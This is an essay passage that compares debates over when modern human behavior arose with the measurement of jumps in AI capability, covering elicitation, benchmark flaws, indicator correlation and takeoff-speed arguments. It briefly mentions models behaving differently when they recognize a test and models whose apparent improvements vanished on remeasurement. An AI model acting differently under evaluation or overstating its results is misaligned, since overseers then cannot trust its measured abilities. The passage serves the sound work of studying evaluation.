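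On either set of dates, the traditions began before the mutation that Klein proposed. Their disappearance is even harder to explain by capacity alone. If the record were a direct measure of mental ability, Jacobs's dates would imply that people in southern Africa lost some of that ability twice. Local groups may have died out, which would end a tradition without showing that people elsewhere were any less able. Sterelny and Hiscock describe the same pattern at Varsche Rivier in South Africa, where people made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone in a distinctive way from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago. After that, the site looks much like others in the region.

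The cause of these losses is much less certain. Powell and colleagues admit that their population estimates show no decline between 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, when many of the modern behaviors were missing. They suggest their method could have missed short population crashes, and they cite evidence that people had largely abandoned the Howiesons Poort sites by about 60,000 years ago. But Vaesen and colleagues cite work by Klein and others that found no link between population and complex behavior in the South African Middle Stone Age.

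Climate alone does not explain the Howiesons Poort tradition well either. Conditions worsened from about 75,000 to 60,000 years ago. The tradition began and flourished during this period on Jacobs's dates, but began before it and outlasted it on Tribolo's.

### What living foragers would leave behind

Archaeologists cannot test the abilities of Still Bay toolmakers, but they can study people whose abilities are not in doubt and ask what those people would leave behind. Stibbard-Hawkes did this in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* for three African forager groups: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest and the G//ana of Botswana. All three have complex languages, myths, rituals and music. Detailed records, mostly from the twentieth century, list 256 kinds of artifact they made or used.

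Stibbard-Hawkes sorted the materials into those that would normally last (stone, bone, shell and metal) and those that would not (wood, leather, seeds and plant fiber). The main analysis left out artifacts with traded materials such as iron, glass and plastic, because ancient foragers did not have those materials. An estimated 8 percent of the remaining Mbuti artifacts, 17 percent of the Hadza artifacts and 24 percent of the G//ana artifacts contained anything durable.

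Only seven of the durable artifacts were symbolic, a category that included ornaments, toys and musical instruments. Five were beads or made of beads. One was a rattle containing bits of eggshell that nobody would recognize as worked, and the last was a Mbuti horn of a kind more often made from wood. The other symbolic artifacts would rot or crumble, including the Mbuti's painted bark cloth and the clay dolls that Hadza children make. Even beads don't always last, since the Hadza also make them from twigs and acacia pods, and the Mbuti use seeds. None of the three groups carves bone figurines or has a record of painting on rock, and neither the Hadza nor the Mbuti bury their dead with elaborate goods.

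The Mbuti would probably fail Klein's standards for modern behavior, and so would the other two groups if they made their beads from seeds. A switch from seeds to ostrich eggshell could then look like the beginning of symbolic thought. Foragers who often move camp have good reason to avoid heavy, durable materials, so the record will overrepresent people who settled in one place. The order in which things first appear in the record can also mislead. Tools for preparing food and making other tools were among the most likely to contain something durable, so they would tend to show up before clothing even if people had invented both at the same time.

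The study counted the kinds of artifact people made, not the number of each kind. A single kind of eggshell bead could leave thousands of examples, so the G//ana might be easy to recognize after all. The records also cover at most about 80 years. Over many thousands of years, people with modern minds might keep reinventing durable symbols. If so, a long absence of such symbols across a whole continent would still suggest that something was different. Stibbard-Hawkes considers this possible but unproven.

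Missing evidence is a stronger sign of missing ability when capable people would usually have left a trace. Suppose a researcher initially gives an ancient population a 50 percent chance of having had the capacity for symbols. If a capable population would leave recognizable evidence 95 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5 percent. If it would leave evidence only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 44 percent. Finding nothing from ten such groups would lower it to about 10 percent, provided the groups were independent. They would not be independent if, for example, they all preferred beads made of wood, which usually decays.

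Stibbard-Hawkes suggests assuming that all members of our genus had comparable abilities until someone shows otherwise. That would correct a habit of underestimating early people, but it would also replace one assumption with another. With evidence this weak, it seems better to leave the question open.

### The same AI model with a better method

Researchers can test the same AI model under new conditions, which archaeologists cannot do with early humans. AI researchers use the term "elicitation" for the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's abilities. Better elicitation can raise scores sharply without any change to the model.

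In 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang tried a new procedure on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A model wrote a solution, then repeatedly checked it for errors and revised it. Without the procedure, the best of 32 attempts earned Gemini 2.5 Pro 32 percent of the marks, Grok 4 21 percent and GPT-5 38 percent. With it, each of the same three models solved five of the six problems. Someone who saw only the scores might have thought that all three companies had released much better models.

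Letting a model process more tokens can have a similar effect. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps a model completed by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the testers.

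### Code that passes the tests but fails review

A test can also make models look more useful than they are. SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems, gives a model a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. As Epoch AI explains, two sets of tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. But a software project's maintainer, the person in charge of it, may reject code that passes both.

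METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports how often this happens. Four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, without being told whether a person or a model wrote each one. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with a 34 percent approval rate would score 50 percent.

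Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests. The models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released.

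A model can also fail a test of a task it is able to do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one repair can reject other valid ones. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a good fix. Models that recognize a test may also behave differently than they do in ordinary use.

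### Rerunning old models with new methods

When a new model and a new method arrive together, testers can separate their effects by trying the new method on the old model. If the old model's scores rise by as much as the original jump, the method brought out ability the old model already had. If they hardly rise, the new model is probably more capable.

Anthropic's 2025 results on SWE-bench Verified are an example. For the scores in the second column, the model attempted each problem several times, and Anthropic chose one attempt using automatic checks and a scoring model. The scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet cover the 489 problems Anthropic could run.

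| | Ordinary method | Several attempts, best one chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 72.5% | 79.4% |

Someone who compared the old model using the ordinary method with the new model using the better method would see a gain of nearly 16 points in three months. About seven of those points came from the method, which helped both models almost equally, and the other nine came from the change of model.

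The UK institute's results point more strongly to capability. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Even if GPT-4o had gained the full 59 percent from a larger budget, it would have completed fewer than three steps.

In July 2026, METR ran a similar comparison by asking models to shorten the training time of a small language model that people had already spent years speeding up. It gave the models the same tools and large budgets for experiments. Spending more money was not enough for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which seemed to make progress until METR measured their final programs again and the improvements disappeared. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

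A failed rerun does not prove that the older model lacks the ability. A method designed for a new model may not suit an old one, and a better method for the old model may turn up later. Testers should therefore try several methods and spend some time adapting each to the older model. The gain may also depend on the combination of model and method. For example, a tool that searches a large codebase is useless to a model that cannot keep track of the results. The old model with the tool and the new model without it would then both score poorly, and there would be no single correct way to divide the gain between the model and the tool.

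The sudden expression of an existing ability can matter as much in practice as a sudden gain in ability. As Stibbard-Hawkes notes, agriculture transformed how people lived without any profound change in their minds. A new way to use AI can also spread faster than a new model, because developers may need months to train a model but anyone can copy a published prompt in minutes. The method may work on many models, including open-weight ones that their developers cannot recall.

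This is a problem for safety tests, because a model that was safe under last year's methods may not be safe under this year's. If a danger threshold were set at 75 percent on a test like SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4 would have scored below it with the ordinary method and above it with several attempts. A company that relied on the first result would need to test the model again whenever a better method appeared, even if the model had not changed.

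## Combining indicators, and the limits of the comparison with archaeology

An analyst usually has several measures of AI progress, such as a benchmark index, a time horizon and a revenue chart. When they all turn upward in the same year, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real jump if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks a real jump is unlikely and puts the odds at 1 to 4, which is a 20 percent chance. An index then bends upward. It would do so 60 percent of the time after a real jump and 20 percent of the time without one, so the bend favors a jump by 3 to 1. Bayes's rule says how far to change one's mind:

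new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence after a jump ÷ chance of the evidence without one)

The new odds of a jump are 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. If a second, independent indicator of the same strength also bends, the odds become 9 to 4, or about 69 percent. But if both indicators contain the same artifact, the second bend adds no evidence, and the chance of a jump stays at 43 percent.

Most pairs of indicators fall somewhere between these cases. If *n* indicators are equally informative and their errors follow a bell curve with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, they are worth this many independent ones:

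effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The table shows the chance of a jump after every indicator has bent upward, starting from the same 20 percent.

| Indicators that bend | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 52% | 44% |
| 5 | 98% | 61% | 45% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% | 46% |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand indicators would be worth slightly less than two independent ones. For AI, nobody knows the value of *ρ*, because Costa found no second long-running program to compare with METR's.

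Shared data can be hard to spot. When Todd looked for an acceleration in 2026, one chart put Anthropic's Claude Mythos on the existing ECI trend, while another, using Anthropic's own version of the index, showed six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the two indices disagreed, perhaps because Anthropic's included more coding tasks. A reader then pointed out that both charts used the same set of measurements, Anthropic's scores, which the first chart had converted to Epoch AI's scale.

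Indicators that stay flat are also evidence. In the example, an indicator stays flat 40 percent of the time after a jump and 80 percent of the time without one, so a flat indicator favors no jump by 2 to 1. If the indicators are independent, two that bend and one that stays flat give a 53 percent chance of a jump. An analyst who left out the flat one would report 69 percent.

### What each explanation predicts

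A count of agreeing indicators leaves out which ones moved and when. The main explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| One broad change in ability | Many unlike indicators move, each after its usual delay |
| A change in some domains only | Indicators in those domains move, and the rest stay on their old trends |
| A change in the tests | Only measures that use those tests move, starting when the tests change |
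| More searching | Counts of discoveries rise, but success per attempt does not |

A better model can lower pretraining loss before its release, raise test scores when it comes out and increase revenue months later. If revenue turned upward first, customers were probably responding to something else.

Archaeologists compare similar patterns when they ask whether modern behavior arrived as a package or as a mosaic. If a single change in the brain produced a package, ornaments, bone tools and long-distance exchange should appear at roughly the same time wherever people with that change lived. In a mosaic, the behaviors appear separately and sometimes vanish again. The African record looks like a mosaic. Sparse digging can make the parts of a package seem to start at different times, but it doesn't explain well why Still Bay and Howiesons Poort toolmaking disappeared from one of the best-studied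 parts of the continent. Scerri and Will's regional review also found no threshold at which the whole package appeared.

Mellars's twelve changes in Europe do look like a package. They fall within a few thousand years and probably had a common cause, but that cause was largely the arrival of new people. Agreement among many indicators can therefore be good evidence of a single cause without showing that the cause was a change in ability.

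*Expanding the causal menu* distinguishes the causes an event requires from those that explain its timing. A fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, but the oxygen was there all along, so only the match explains why the fire started when it did. Similarly, a modern brain may have been necessary for making beads but present long before people made many of them, while growing contact between groups may explain why beads became common when they did. Sometimes two causes change together, as when someone turns on the gas and strikes a match. Both then make a difference, so it would be wrong to look for a single cause.

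In 2024, ECI and the time horizon began rising faster, but WeirdML did not. That pattern fits both a real change in some domains and the critics' claim that the first two measures share an artifact. The 2026 indicators are less alike. A flaw in ECI's scale could not have changed OpenAI's pretraining loss, and neither could have raised the number of bugs in cURL. But METR found uneven growth across types of discovery, and the changes did not all start together. Anthropic's models began to improve faster in about October 2025, OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, and reports of serious software flaws surged after April. This sequence could come from one broad change with different delays, or from separate changes at two companies followed by a well-funded search for bugs.

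### A working procedure

Much of an apparent jump in capability can disappear when it is checked. In a hypothetical case, reports of software flaws rise from 100 a month to 600 after a company releases a new model.

1. Fix the scale. The analyst chooses the quantity that matters before studying the graph, in this case serious flaws that a program's maintainers have confirmed. These rose from 40 a month to 200, a fivefold increase.

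2. Hold the instrument constant. The rules for calling a flaw serious became looser during the period. Under the old rules, the later figure is 160, so the increase is fourfold. For a benchmark, this step means using the same version, prompts, computing budget and grader. Costa cites a study in which identical answers received different scores when researchers replaced the AI model that graded them.

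3. Adjust for effort. Spending on the search doubled, so the number of flaws found per dollar only doubled too. This correction may be too large, because the second million dollars usually finds fewer flaws than the first.

4. Look for a negative control. The new model cannot analyze one type of software, and nobody spent more on searching it, yet reports of flaws there rose by 25 percent. People had probably become readier to report what they found. Dividing 2 by 1.25 leaves an increase of 1.6 times.

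5. Rerun old models. On a fixed body of code, the previous model finds 1.2 times as many flaws with the new search tools as it did with the old ones. Dividing 1.6 by 1.2 leaves 1.33, so the new model itself is about a third better at finding flaws.

6. State in advance what would count. Suppose an analyst watches ten independent indicators, each with a 20 percent chance of bending when nothing has changed. There is a 62 percent chance that at least two will bend, and it is easy to explain afterward why those two were the important ones. Todd avoided some of this by listing what to watch over the next three months, including whether Mythos could complete six-hour tasks 80 percent of the time and whether the next one or two major releases would also beat the ECI trend. A numerical threshold for every item would have left less room for reinterpretation. Costa also recommends testing the forecasting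 method on past data, under rules fixed beforehand, to see whether it still works after a benchmark changes.

7. Report a range of dates. If a model from January fails a fair test and one from June passes it, the ability appeared somewhere between the two. The analyst should say whether the dates refer to the end of training or to public release.

The result of the first five steps is uncertain. If each of the last four corrections could easily be off by 20 percent in either direction, and the errors are independent, the new model could plausibly be anywhere from slightly worse than the old one to nearly twice as good. A sixfold rise in reports would then be compatible with no improvement. The corrections may also interact, for instance if the new tools help the new model more than the old one.

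### Where the comparison fails

AI researchers have some large advantages over archaeologists. They can run an open-weight model from 2024 on a new test, repeat a doubtful result many times and change one condition at a time. When two explanations predict different scores for the next model, researchers usually have to wait only a few months for that model. Archaeologists do find new sites, but they cannot observe how the people of Blombos Cave would have behaved under better conditions.

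AI developers know which benchmarks the public follows and can train their models for them, so a trend in scores on a well-known test may partly reflect how much attention developers paid to it. The archaeological record does not have this bias, because people in the Middle Stone Age did not know which objects archaeologists would later count as signs of a modern mind.

Evidence also goes missing for different reasons in the two fields. Rivers and acidic soil destroy bone whether or not it supports a theory, whereas a company can look at a result before deciding whether to publish it. Suppose a company runs 100 internal tests, and 50 of them show faster progress. If it publishes 40 of those and 10 of the others, 80 percent of the published results will show faster progress. A correction based on the age of the evidence would not remove this bias.

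Independent certification helps with this problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that most of the strongest claims about AI passing human experts came from companies assessing their own systems. An exception was Google DeepMind's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which was officially certified and earned on problems that were new that year.

No archaeologist has private evidence that would settle the human revolution debate, but AI companies may already have enough to settle whether AI progress sped up. Outsiders could therefore learn more from one full disclosure than from years of better statistics.

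### Human evolution as a precedent for sudden AI gains

Some writers use prehistory more directly, as evidence about how AI will develop. Humans and chimpanzees separated a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, yet only humans have traveled to the Moon. If small changes to an ape's brain had such large effects, small changes to an AI system might too. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the modern dispute to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued online that AI would transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed.

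In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of his posts from that debate, Yudkowsky suggested that one improvement in the human line had made the next more likely. Better understanding of others might have led to language, and language to politics, which rewarded cleverness. The result could look like a jump even if natural selection did not speed up. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each split atom set off an average of 1.0006 further splits. At that rate a reaction grows about 400-fold over 10,000 rounds, while at 0.9994 it shrinks by about the same factor, so a tiny, continuous change in the reactor can turn a shrinking reaction into a growing one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that human evolution is a sample of one.

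Yudkowsky made the case more carefully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Evolution took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. Human brains also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, although they use a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient. Yudkowsky concluded that the returns on improving intelligence were at least not falling sharply, so an AI that could improve its own design might advance very quickly.

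Changes in search effort also confound this argument. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably became stronger as our ancestors relied more on their brains to compete, so brains may have grown faster without becoming any easier to improve. *My thoughts on takeoff speeds* goes further and suggests that evolution hardly selected for general intelligence until recently. On that view, the apparent jump marks when the search began, and later progress could have been continuous, though fast by evolutionary standards.

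The best-known reply, Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), rests on the same idea. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for science or building up culture. A selection process can smoothly improve what it selects for while other abilities change abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all along, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Christiano's "slow" scenario is still extremely fast. It requires only that the world economy double over some four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Even so, Christiano gave a faster takeoff about a one in three chance.

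Yudkowsky replied, in a 2021 exchange with Christiano, that chimpanzees have perhaps 95 percent of the machinery of a human brain but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. He argued that an AI system could likewise contain nearly all the ideas behind a much more powerful successor and still accomplish very little. He added that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small set of changes that enabled many new abilities at once, so such changes must exist.

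Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* explains how gradual change could have this effect. If people copy a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, it passes through ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent, it passes through 20. This small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill lasts, and culture may suddenly become worth having. Ngo doubts that developers will always notice simple changes of this kind, since AI researchers once dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's models. A commenter on Ngo's piece agreed that the question is whether people would overlook such changes in AI, since simple changes to an ape obviously existed.

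Yudkowsky's argument holds up against most of the archaeological criticism described earlier because it concerns the several million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. On that scale, moving the date of the first beads from 50,000 to 142,000 years ago makes little difference. The criticism does weaken any version of the argument that relies on a small change in the brain having started modern thought 50,000 years ago, because the African record counts against a single starting point.

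The decay of older evidence also cannot explain the later acceleration in technology, because stone lasts and the early stone tools really did change slowly. Toolmakers made handaxes for more than a million years, while in the last 100,000 years people have gone from shell beads to spacecraft. But much of the acceleration came after farming began, roughly 12,000 years ago, long after people had modern brains. In Yudkowsky's own account, farming made trade regular, trade required records of debts, and those records led to writing.

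This acceleration is therefore better evidence that accumulated knowledge is powerful than that individual ability suddenly increased. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* raises the same doubt about the comparison with chimpanzees, because humans may owe much of their success to language and shared innovations.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that human abilities took off because people began to pass on what they had learned, which genes could not do. AI may not be able to repeat that gain, because models already get much of it from training on what people have written. In 2013, Yudkowsky considered whether learning to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain, but thought humans might have realized only a small part of it. An AI could copy a skill to thousands of others, whereas a person needs years to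 teach one. Researchers could test whether AI agents benefit from sharing what they learn by giving the same problems to two equally large groups of identical agents and allowing sharing in only one group.
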